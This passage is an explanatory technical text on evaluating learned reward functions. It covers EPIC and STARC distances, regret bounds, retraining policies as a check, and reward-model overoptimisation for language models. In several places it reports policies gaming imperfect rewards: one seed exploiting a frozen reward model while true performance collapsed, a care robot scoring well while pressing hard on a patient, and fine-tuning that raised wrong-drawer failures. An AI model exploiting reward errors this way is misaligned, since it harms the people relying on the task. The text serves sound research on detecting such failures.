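An evaluator can start with transitions from a random policy, the best available expert, and a mixture that switches between the two. Adding some randomness to the expert is a useful variant because it widens coverage. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) does this with a near-optimal policy and measures EPIC distance both on the resulting data and on a uniform distribution over feasible transitions. If random movement would be dangerous, as with a car or a medical device, any data that involve it should come from a simulator.

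The evaluator should then report a separate distance for each distribution, with its interval. Mirage's three distances average 0.138, which makes it look better than either AIRL reward and hides the serious error that one distribution exposed. Distances should be compared only within a distribution, because their scale differs between distributions. If a reward does well on most distributions and badly on one, that one is worth examining more closely.

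Finally, the evaluator can search for the transitions on which the two rewards disagree most. Differences between the raw rewards would mostly reflect shaping, so it is better to canonicalise both rewards first and rescale them to mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared gap between the rescaled rewards is 4D², so sorting the transitions by gap shows which ones contribute most to the distance. Those that the learned reward overrates should be examined first, since training will steer a policy toward them. Underrating does less harm unless it affects something the policy needs to do.

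This sorting finds errors only on transitions already in the data. To find others, the evaluator can train a policy in a simulator with the gap as its reward. In the maze, such a policy would be rewarded for going to the mirage and almost nowhere else. The simulator also excludes impossible transitions, where a network's largest errors may not matter in practice.

When the reference is a fitted network, a large gap between the two rewards doesn't show which one is wrong, so a person has to judge the transition. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a method that creates hypothetical behaviours, uses a learned model of the dynamics to keep them realistic, and asks a user to label them with rewards. The method was designed to train a reward, but the same questions could be used to test one.

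A search for disagreement between the learned reward and the reference will miss any error they share, because the gap there is zero. To find shared errors, the evaluator can also search for the behaviour that the learned reward scores highest and show it to a person.

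## What a small distance says about the trained policy

The robot's owner cares about regret, which the EPIC distance, a number between 0 and 1, doesn't measure directly. Gleave and colleagues proved an upper bound on regret that shrinks to zero as the distance does, but the bound is so loose that the distances learned rewards achieve in practice guarantee very little about regret.

### The EPIC regret bound

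Let R be the true reward and A the learned reward, and suppose the robot follows a policy that is optimal for A. Then

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖ · D(A,R) / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, measured as its root mean square over the coverage distribution. The bound includes it because doubling the true reward doubles the regret but leaves the distance unchanged. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, the total weight of all future steps. With γ = 0.99, it is 100.

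K measures how well the coverage distribution matches what the policies do. At every time step, the probability of each transition under the optimal policy for A, and under the optimal policy for R, must be at most K times its probability in the coverage distribution. If the trained robot ends up repeating one transition forever, and that transition makes up 1% of the coverage distribution, K is at least 100. If the coverage distribution leaves that transition out, no K is large enough and the theorem doesn't apply.

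This factor corrects for rare errors. In the example of the overrated cooker, the distance was 0.05 when one case in 10,000 involved the cooker and 0.005 when one in a million did. But the trained robot always goes to the cooker, so K is at least 10,000 for the first distance and at least a million for the second. K times the distance is therefore at least 500 for the first and at least 5,000 for the second.

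The proof starts from the fact that the EPIC distance D is half the root-mean-square gap between the two rewards after canonicalising and rescaling them. The average absolute gap can't exceed the root-mean-square gap, so it is at most 2D.

Any single policy's transitions are at most K times as common as in the coverage distribution, so the two rescaled rewards differ by at most 2KD on average at each step, and the policy's returns under them differ by at most 2KD/(1 − γ). The learned reward can therefore underrate the best policy and overrate the robot's policy by up to that much each. Since the robot's policy scores at least as high as the best policy under the learned reward, its true loss is at most twice that bound, or 4KD/(1 − γ).

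The last step multiplies by the size of the canonical reward to undo the rescaling. The canonical reward is a sum of four terms, none larger than ‖R‖, so its size is at most 4‖R‖, which turns the factor of 4 into 16. Nyanhongo and colleagues adapted the same argument to their SRRD distance, but DARD was introduced without a regret bound.

### Putting numbers into the bound

Suppose γ = 0.99 and ‖R‖ = 1, so a policy earning 1 on every step has a return of 100, and the evaluator wants to guarantee a regret below 10. K is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if both policies produce exactly the coverage distribution at every step. Even then, the distance has to be below 10 × 0.01/16 = 0.00625, which means a correlation above 0.9999.

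A three-by-three grid with five actions has 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 conceivable transitions. If coverage is uniform over all of them, K can be as high as 405, and the distance has to be below about 0.000015. If moves are deterministic and coverage includes only the 45 possible transitions, the threshold rises to about 0.00014.

In the maze experiment, the network fitted to reward values had a distance of 0.036 on random movement. Even with K = 1, that distance would guarantee only that regret is below 58. Yet policies trained on the network did almost as well as those trained on the maze's own reward. In a second maze with the wall in a different place, the policies trained on the network did slightly better, with an average true return of −6.30 against −6.59. No policy can beat one that is optimal for the true reward, so the second result must reflect imperfect training.

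The maze is continuous, so it needs a different version of the theorem, which assumes that neither reward changes too steeply between similar transitions. That version adds a term for how far the policies' transitions lie from the coverage distribution, and this term doesn't shrink when the distance does. Gleave and colleagues proved that regret still tends to zero as the distance does if, among other conditions, the coverage distribution has at least some minimum density everywhere. Skalse and colleagues point out that some of the theory fails if the evaluator uses one distribution to canonicalise the rewards and another to compare them. The maze experiment did this, because next states depended on current states in the coverage data but not in the averages that remove shaping.

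The EPIC bound is informative only when the distance D is below 0.125, which corresponds to a correlation above about 0.97. By the reasoning in the proof, neither policy's return can be further from zero than K‖R‖/(1 − γ), so regret is at most 2K‖R‖/(1 − γ) whatever the learned reward is. The EPIC bound improves on this only if 16D is less than 2.

An evaluator can get a tighter bound by measuring the size of the canonical reward instead of assuming the worst case of 4‖R‖. If the canonical reward is about as large as the original, the factor of 16 in the bound falls to 4, and the bound gives some information for any distance below 0.5. Guaranteeing a regret below 10 in the example would still require a distance below 0.025 at best.

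*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, summarises the theorem as an upper bound on the performance difference between the two policies. That is correct, but how much a given distance guarantees depends on the size of the multiplier. The theorem justifies using EPIC as a target, since a learning method that keeps reducing the distance under adequate coverage must eventually produce rewards whose optimal policies are good. But a distance of 0.036 is not enough on its own to approve a particular reward. The theorem also applies only to optimal policies, so it doesn't cover a policy whose training stopped early or got stuck.

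### Adding the reference error

If the evaluator measured the distance from a stand-in P with reference error ε, the triangle inequality gives

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖ · (D(A,P) + ε) / (1 − γ)

Even when a learned reward copies P exactly, the bound is still 16K‖R‖ε/(1 − γ). Once ε reaches 0.125, this version of the bound is uninformative for every learned reward. In the kneeling example, mislabelling 5% of the images gave an ε of 0.22.

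The choice among four places to leave a cup shows how loose the bound is. The true rewards were 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the copy of P was 0.316 from the truth. K is 4 because the four outcomes have equal weight and the robot always picks one. There is only one step, so γ can be 0, and the bound is 16 × 4 × 1.87 × 0.316 ≈ 38. The robot loses 1, and the most it could lose is 3.

The evaluator also can't compute this limit without the true reward, because ‖R‖ is the true reward's size and K depends on the optimal policy for that reward. At best, they can estimate both from the stand-in.

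### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues argue that the size of the reward is the wrong yardstick for regret. They compare regret with the range of J, which is the difference in true return between the best and worst policies. They call a distance d *sound* if there is a constant U such that, for any true reward R and learned reward A, and any two policies where A rates the second at least as highly as the first,

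true return lost by switching to the second ≤ U × range × d(A,R)

This covers any switch approved under the learned reward, including those partway through training, so a small value of a sound distance is enough to rule out a large loss. A distance is *complete* if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some approved switch loses at least L × range × d(A,R). (The full definition also requires a distance of 0 between two rewards that each give all policies the same value.) A large value of a complete distance therefore means that some approved switch loses a lot.

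Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and that EPIC is neither. EPIC isn't sound because ‖R‖ can be huge when the range is tiny. The two door rewards that share a value of 1,000 for an impossible move are only 0.003 apart under EPIC. If the robot starts in the hall, the range is 3.2, and a robot trained on the wrong reward loses the full 3.2. The EPIC bound still holds because the 1,000 makes ‖R‖ about 354, but it limits the loss only to roughly 300. EPIC isn't complete because it can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically.

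This doesn't make it easier to convert a STARC distance into a regret figure. The theorems guarantee that U and L exist for each environment but don't give useful values for them. Skalse and colleagues also proved that any two distances with both properties stay within fixed factors of each other, and concluded that nobody should expect to improve on STARC significantly. But those factors can be large. In their experiments, STARC distances that differed only in their norms had correlations with regret ranging from 0.707 to 0.873.

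Completeness also requires a fixed environment. Gleave and colleagues observed that no distance can put a lower limit on regret in every environment. In their example, the next state is random whatever the robot does. If rewards depend only on states, not actions, every policy earns the same on average, so regret is zero even for a terrible learned reward. The EPIC distance between two such rewards stays the same in this environment, while the STARC distance falls to 0.

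### Rewards as directions

Angles between rewards are related to regret for a geometric reason. A policy's *occupancy measure* lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. A reward therefore acts as a direction, and a policy's return depends on how far its occupancy measure lies in that direction.

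The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, and for any reward, at least one corner is optimal. The direction of the reward's projection onto the space the polytope occupies determines which corners are optimal, and shaping doesn't change that direction. Every STARC distance is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle between two projected rewards.

In the simplest case, the robot chooses once between the dishwasher, the desk and the floor, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Its policies form a triangle with one corner for each option.

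| Learned reward | Angle from the true reward | Robot's choice | Regret | Worst loss from any approved switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0° | Dishwasher | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 60° | Desk | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 60° | Dishwasher | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 180° | Floor | 2 | 2 |

The two rewards at 60° have the same worst loss, but only one leads the robot to the wrong place. The other could still do harm during training. It gives an average of 1 both to a robot that picks the dishwasher or the desk by coin toss and to one that always uses the floor, so it would not penalize a switch from the first to the second, which lowers the true reward from 1.5 to 0.

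Regret also changes in jumps. If the learned reward gradually turns towards the desk, the robot keeps choosing the dishwasher until the angle reaches 30°, and then its regret jumps from 0 to 1. If the reward turns the other way, the choice doesn't change until 90°. So even a perfect measure of the angle can't exactly predict the regret of a policy that is optimal for the learned reward.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used this picture to explain why training too hard on an imperfect reward can lower the true reward. They generated random environments, paired a true reward with proxies at various angles from it, and optimised policies for each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell. If the angle is below 90°, early progress on the proxy nearly always raises the true reward. Once the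 policy reaches the edge of the shape, it has to follow the edge, which can lead to a corner with less true reward. A proxy at a fixed distance from the true reward can therefore produce a good policy after light training and a worse one after heavy training.

### How closely distance tracks regret in random environments

The main experimental evidence for STARC comes from a study of 49,152 reward pairs. Skalse and colleagues generated 192 random environments and 16 random pairs of rewards in each. Two random rewards are usually far apart, so the team blended each pair in 16 steps to get some pairs that were close together. For each resulting pair, they found the optimal policy for each reward, measured how much it lost under the other reward as a share of the range of possible returns, and averaged the two losses.

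The table shows how strongly each distance correlated with that average. "Weighted" means that each transition counts according to its probability in the environment.

| Canonical form | L2 norms | L1 norms | Weighted L2 norms | L2 without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.615 | 0.304 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.823 | 0.122 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.125 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.856 | 0.146 |

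Rescaling the rewards made the most difference. Without it, even VAL's correlation was only 0.146. Weighting closed more than half of the gap between EPIC and VAL under L2 norms, which suggests that much of EPIC's disadvantage came from transitions that rarely or never happen. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a version of VAL that removes shaping but not redistribution and uses weighting in its last step.

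A correlation of 0.856 is high, but it leaves about 27% of the variance in regret unexplained. The blending also produced everything from near-copies to unrelated rewards, and a wide range of distances tends to raise a correlation. An evaluator choosing between two decent learned rewards is comparing distances within a small part of that range, where distance probably predicts regret less reliably.

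### Equally close weights, different behaviour

Wilde and Alonso-Mora reached a much less favourable conclusion about *alignment*, a different measure of closeness. Researchers often use it to score how well a robot has learned the weights a user gives to the features of a path. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones, and it equals 1 for a perfect match.

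Their first example is a robot that moves at constant speed and can choose how tightly to turn. The two features are the path's length and jerkiness, both costs that the user cares about equally. The table shows two estimates of the user's weights and the reward lost by using each one on drives to two different goals.

| | Weights (length, jerkiness) | Alignment | Regret, first goal | Regret, second goal |
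|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate A | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Estimate B | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

The estimates are equally close to the user's weights, but B's path to the first goal loses more than six times as much as A's. For the second goal, A's path is worse than B's, which is as good as the user's own. Neither alignment nor a test at the first goal would have predicted this reversal.

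Wilde and Alonso-Mora then proved two worst-case theorems. The first shows that if alignment is even slightly below 1, there is no limit on how much reward the robot can lose. The second shows that even if a robot using an estimate earns nearly all the available reward in the training task, its share can be arbitrarily close to zero in some test tasks.

An estimate can align closely with the user's reward and still lead to a large loss. Suppose only two paths are available, and one is 2,000 units shorter than the other but 2,900 units jerkier. Estimate B scores the shorter path higher by 0.6 × 2,000 − 0.4 × 2,900 = 40, so a policy that maximizes B chooses it. The user scores that path lower by 450, which is the loss. Multiplying both differences by ten raises the loss to 4,500 but leaves the alignment at 0.98.

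This doesn't contradict the soundness of STARC. Skalse and colleagues fix the environment and measure loss as a share of the range, while the first theorem lets the task vary and measures loss in absolute terms. The alignment of the weight vectors also ignores how much each feature varies among the paths the robot can take, so the angle between the weight vectors can differ from the angle between the rewards. In the calculation, the weight vectors are only 11° apart, but the rewards rank the only two paths in opposite orders, so a distance between the rewards themselves would be at its maximum.

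To see whether such cases are common, Wilde and Alonso-Mora tested three tasks: driving past people, driving near another car in a simulator, and serving drinks with a robot arm. They drew 100 random sets of weights instead of learning any, and treated some as users and all as estimates. For each estimate, they computed the alignment and the share of the best possible reward it earned. They repeated this with 40 random seeds, for 1,000 combinations of user and task instance.

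| Task | Mean correlation, alignment and reward | Lowest and highest | Mean correlation, training and test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving past people | 0.41 | −0.30 to 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Driving near a car | 0.45 | −0.39 to 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Serving drinks | 0.45 | −0.06 to 0.87 | 0.80 |

Results for individual instances varied widely around the averages. In some instances, reward rose almost in a straight line with alignment. Others were so easy that nearly any estimate with an alignment above 0.5 did well. In the worst, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the reward, on a scale normalised for each plot. Wilde and Alonso-Mora attribute the weak relationship to the same jumps that occur in the triangle. When a robot plans a path around an obstacle, many sets of weights produce the same detour, but past some point a slightly higher weight on path length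 sends the robot round the other side.

### Why the two studies differ

The correlations of 0.41 to 0.45 and of 0.78 to 0.87 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much better STARC or EPIC is than alignment. Skalse and colleagues compared reward values across transitions, while Wilde and Alonso-Mora compared weights, which don't reflect the available paths.

The robot tasks also compared a narrower range of rewards. All their random weights were positive, so no two sets of weights could be more than 90° apart, and with many features a typical pair has an alignment of about 0.75. The random environments included both near-copies and nearly unrelated rewards, and this wider range favours a higher correlation.

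Skalse and colleagues also pooled their results across environments and averaged each policy's return over 32 starting states. A small error in a reward might change the robot's action in only a few of those states, so regret tends to grow gradually. In the path-planning tasks, the robot chooses one whole path from one starting point, and a small error can make it choose an entirely different path. Wilde and Alonso-Mora computed a separate correlation for each user and instance before averaging, so the bad cases are not hidden by pooling.

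Neither study tested both kinds of measure on the same tasks. An evaluator can do this on a small scale by making several dozen altered copies of the reference reward, some only slightly wrong, and planning or training a policy on each in the environment where the robot will work. The correlation between distance and regret among the slightly wrong copies is the relevant one for choosing between two good learned rewards.

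## Training new policies as a second check

Since the regret bounds are too loose to approve a reward on its distance alone, an evaluator who can afford it should also train policies on the reward and see what they do. This is the rollout method, and it's most informative when the policies had no part in learning the reward:

1. Freeze the learned reward so that it no longer changes.
2. Train several new policies on it, each from random initial weights and with its own random seed.
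3. Train the same number of policies on the reference, with the same algorithm, settings and number of steps.
4. Record every policy's return under both rewards.
5. Repeat the test in a changed environment.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* uses *relearning* to mean the first two steps. The policies from step 3 show what the training can achieve when the reward is right by definition.

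Training new policies takes time. Gleave and colleagues estimated that training three policies on each of five rewards in their simplest task, the point on a line, would take about four hours, compared with seconds for the quick version of EPIC. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues skipped the test in their pandemic, insulin and motorway simulators because training any policy there takes a lot of computation and finding an optimal one is intractable.

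### False negatives and false positives

A false negative occurs when the learned reward is fine but training fails to optimise it. *EvIL* (2024) trained new policies on rewards from inverse reinforcement learning in four simulated bodies. The policies earned negative reward in Ant and stopped improving at a mediocre level in Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. Combining several reward models and resetting the policy during reward learning helped a lot, and adding a shaping term to the reward helped further. Shaping with a potential changes neither the optimal policies nor the EPIC distance, so any gain from it comes from easier training. A low return without shaping would therefore be partly due to the optimiser.

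The returns from step 4 help separate the two causes. Suppose a new policy does worse under the reference than a policy trained on the reference. If the new policy also scores lower under the learned reward, the optimiser failed to find a policy that scores higher on the reward it was given, and the test provides little evidence about that reward. If the new policy scores higher under the learned reward, the two rewards rank the policies differently.

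A false positive occurs when a bad reward happens to produce good behaviour in the test environment. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward is highest for A, then C, then B. The robot goes to A under both rewards. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the learned reward sends it to C, the user's least favourite. In the original cup task, A is the dishwasher, B the desk and C the floor. A robot with this reward has no regret while the kitchen is open, but if the kitchen is locked, it puts the cup on the floor, for a return of 1 instead of 4.5.

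Changing the environment can expose such errors if the change is large enough. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from 100 expert demonstrations in small random environments, then trained policies on those rewards under 1,000 sets of dynamics that the learner had never seen. The worst loss was 0.182 when all the demonstrations came from one environment, 0.029 when the learner chose among ten quite different environments, and 0.032 when it took the ten in turn. Copying the expert's actions from a single environment, without using a reward, lost 0.150, so the reward learned there transferred worse than imitation. In a separate comparison where the ten training environments were equivalent, all the methods performed about equally well on them. An evaluator who changes only details that don't affect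 what the reward has to get right would also see no problem.

### Returns in the two mazes

Gleave and colleagues ran this test in both their mazes, with nine policies per reward in each. In the altered maze, the old route runs into the wall, so they trained new policies there on the same frozen rewards. They measured returns using the maze's own reward, and returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance, random movement | Policy trained with the reward | New policies, original maze | New policies, altered maze |
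|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maze's own | 0.00006 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to reward values | 0.036 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Small distances corresponded to good returns in both mazes. The distance also tracked regret closely when Gleave and colleagues tested versions of each reward from partway through learning.

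In the altered maze, policies trained on the reward fitted to comparisons did better than policies trained on the maze's own reward, and the 95% intervals don't overlap (−5.22 to −4.88 against −7.14 to −5.82). The learned reward was apparently easier to optimise than the correct one. A difference of about a point between policies trained on two rewards in this maze is therefore weak evidence that one reward is more accurate.

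The AIRL results are the best argument for using new policies. AIRL trains a reward to tell the expert's behaviour from a policy's, while training the policy to make that harder. The policy trained alongside the state-only reward returned −5.43, close to the −5.19 from training on the maze's own reward. New policies trained on the same reward after it was frozen returned −27.3. The other AIRL reward was the furthest from the reference and trained the worst new policies, but it would have come first in the table if judged only by the policy trained alongside it.

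Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards are reasonable on the transitions the original policy makes but not on the different ones a new policy makes as it learns. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since the nine policies trained on the state-only reward all scored about the same and the same training code worked well on three other rewards.

### Why a reward can fail new policies

The same thing happens when rewards are learned from comparisons. A sampling policy trains on the current version of the reward and produces the behaviour that people compare next. Researchers usually report how well this policy does. Someone who only needs a policy for that exact environment can keep the sampling policy and discard the reward, but *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* argues that this is a way of learning a policy rather than a reward.

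Its main experiment used HalfCheetah, with simulated answers to 2,000 comparisons. The researchers varied how long the sampling policy trained, up to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Training the sampling policy longer raised its return but lowered the return of the new policies.

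The researchers suggest that a well-trained sampling policy mostly produces good running, so the comparisons contain little else. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the range from bad to good much more evenly. A new policy starts out flailing, and a reward learned from few examples of flailing guides it poorly. This hypothesis is based on looking at the data, and the effect did not appear in a small gridworld.

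Another gridworld shows a different cause. It has an inside and an outside room joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The sampling policies mostly stayed inside, so they collected little data from the outside room. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the sampling policy, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The network had given some outside squares a higher reward than any inside square, and new policies went there.

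Averaging five networks removed the failure. Every new policy then did at least as well as the sampling policy that had trained with its reward, while the sampling policies barely changed. The networks trained on resampled data and tended to assign falsely high rewards to different squares, so averaging lowered these false peaks. The researchers warn that this fix may not work on larger problems.

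### How many seeds, and how long

Recent studies suggest training the new policies for longer and reporting every run. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) started from a flawed hand-written reward and learned a correction from preferences. They then trained new policies on the corrected rewards with different seeds, and these policies were near-optimal in simulators of traffic, pandemics and glucose control. Longer training improved the pandemic policy, but the glucose policy got worse when it trained for substantially more steps than the researchers had used while learning the correction.

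They advise using the same number of steps in both phases, which is sensible for someone who wants a working policy. An evaluator should train the policy for longer, because a reward that works only if training stops in time still gives a high score to some bad behaviour.

An average over seeds can hide such a failure. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a baseline that trains policies on a frozen reward model. In one seed, the policy exploited the model's errors until its predicted return far exceeded any achievable true return, while its actual performance collapsed. The effect on the mean was small and not statistically significant. If a failure like this occurs in one run in ten, an evaluator with three seeds will miss it 73% of the time, and one with nine seeds 39%.

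### Reading distance and return together

An evaluator who has both a distance and a set of returns can get four combinations, because the distance can be small or large and the returns can be low or high. Returns count as low here if they are well below those of policies trained on the reference reward.

| Distance | Return | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | High | The reward and the optimiser both work here, or the reward shares the reference's errors | Where the reference came from |
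| Small | Low | The optimiser failed, or the coverage distribution left out places that the new policies go | Both rewards' scores for the policies, and the distance on the new policies' own transitions |
| Large | High | The rewards differ where it doesn't matter in this environment, the coverage is unsuitable, or the distance estimate is noisy | A changed environment, and the distance from the reference to a shaped copy of itself |
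| Large | Low | The learned reward is probably wrong, unless the reference is | Whether people also dislike the policy's behaviour |

Rewards closer to the reference often train better policies. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to grade a simulated robot arm's progress from videos, on a scale of 1 to 5. They took versions of the model from different stages of training, measured each one's average error on held-out videos, and used each as the reward for training a robot. Across three tasks, the model's accuracy and the robot's performance correlated at 0.83. The versions ranged from an untrained model to a finished one, so the correlation may be weaker among good models.

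In the Mirage case, the distance was small but the return was low because the random data rarely reached the one spot that attracts trained policies. The opposite mismatch also occurred in the maze, where the network fitted to reward values trained good policies even though it was far from the reference when the distance was measured only inside the small "jail" square. In the small gridworld where more training did no harm, the EPIC distance began to rise after 400,000 steps, but the returns of new policies stayed high. Those returns don't show whether the extra distance is harmless, since the reward may have become wrong about squares that matter only in another layout.

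### Errors in the reference stay hidden

Both checks in the diagnosis, distance and return, depend on the reference, so a flawed reference can make both score a wrong reward above the true one. In the example with four places to leave a cup, a copy of the flawed stand-in P is closer to P than the true reward is. A robot trained on the copy also earns 3 under P, the highest possible return, while one trained on the true reward earns 2.

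Real benchmarks have this problem too. One task in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* has a simulated robot scratch a patient's itch. A trained policy earned at least 75% of the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. People watching videos may miss this, because force is hard to see. In that suite of care tasks, human ratings of whether the robot had done its job correlated with the benchmark's score at only 0.36, compared with 0.78 for a suite of simpler arm tasks.

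A reference can also be correct but leave out a distinction that matters. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy to open the middle of several drawers, using Robometer, a frozen reward model that scores camera images. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own task-completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. RoboReward's finished model had the same flaw as Robometer. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training on Robometer.

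An evaluator who looked only at success would have seen a modest shortfall against the control. A return based on completion is the same whether the policy opens the wrong drawer or none. Luo and colleagues found the problem because they counted these two failures separately.

Fine-tuning usually penalizes a policy for moving away from the initial one. When that penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all of the initial policy's attempts. Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, so training increased both successes and wrong-drawer failures, even though successes scored higher.

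An evaluator can therefore look for this problem before training anything by running the initial policy, sorting its attempts by outcome, and checking whether the reward scores any harmful outcome above the attempts that outcome could replace. This check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, and correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of the main simulated studies. Someone still has to name the harmful outcome in advance and, without a simulator to label the attempts, watch the videos.

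## Language models: using a larger reward model as the standard

No simulator can return the correct reward for a story or a medical answer. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human labellers, which gives evaluators a standard for such text. Researchers were still using this design in 2026.

### The gold-model experiment

In this design, smaller reward models, called proxies, learn from the labels of the 6-billion-parameter gold model. Gao and colleagues optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded how both the proxy and the gold model scored the policy's answers. They call it overoptimisation when the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

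They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

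Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the initial policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. Roughly, α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. Each method has its own α and β.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) Suppose α = 0.8 and β = 0.16. The gain then peaks at 1 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, the gain falls to 0.93. It would return to zero only at d = 5, which corresponds to about 200 billion answers.

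The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the peak gain is 0.74, at d = 7.4. The curve's formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. β fell smoothly as the proxies got larger, so larger proxies were harder to overoptimise. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so one can't use KL to compare the two methods. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

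Random noise in the proxy doesn't explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score would still rise, by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score. Gao and colleagues think the fall mostly happens because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the proxy then rewards length well past the point where it helps.

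### How much optimisation the labels can support

The values of α and β also depend on how many comparisons the proxy learned from, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this. A theory published in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplies one. It treats the gold reward of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and assumes that a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in gold reward can't exceed

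σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second term in the minimum comes from the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. At most, we can learn from the labels which of these is best, and the highest of N normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The limit from K has the same form because a policy with a budget of K can do about as well as picking the best of e^K answers.

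If p is 1% and there are 100,000 comparisons, the labels limit the gain to 3.9σ, and increasing the KL divergence beyond 7.6 can't raise that limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.45σ. The theory also shows that when K and M are large, some sets of comparisons, with a suitable proxy, come within a factor of about √2 of the limit, even if the labels have Bradley-Terry noise.

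The earlier work required fitting a new curve for each amount of data. The new theory implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The theory also explains the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where the gain grows roughly with √K.

The limit doesn't explain why the gold reward falls. In the proof that the limit is nearly attainable, the proxy scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the labels. Optimising harder against such a proxy can't lower the expected gold reward, so the curve levels off. It can fall only if the proxy makes worse use of its labels, as a trained network presumably does.

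The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the researchers recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these highest scores, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

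A curve in plain log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. When the labels had no noise, √log M fit better for the larger proxies, by a small but statistically significant margin. The two forms are hard to tell apart because √log M only rises from 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole range, so the evidence for slow, logarithmic returns to more labels is much stronger than the evidence for the square root.

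The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, and left tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work. Their gold model is from the Llama family and their proxies are from the Qwen family, so they have less in common than in the original design, but the gold model still both supplies the labels and grades the result.

### Ensembles under a gold model

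Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether several proxies are harder for a policy to exploit than one. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that the AlpacaFarm project had trained on human preferences. They trained five proxies on its labels and combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

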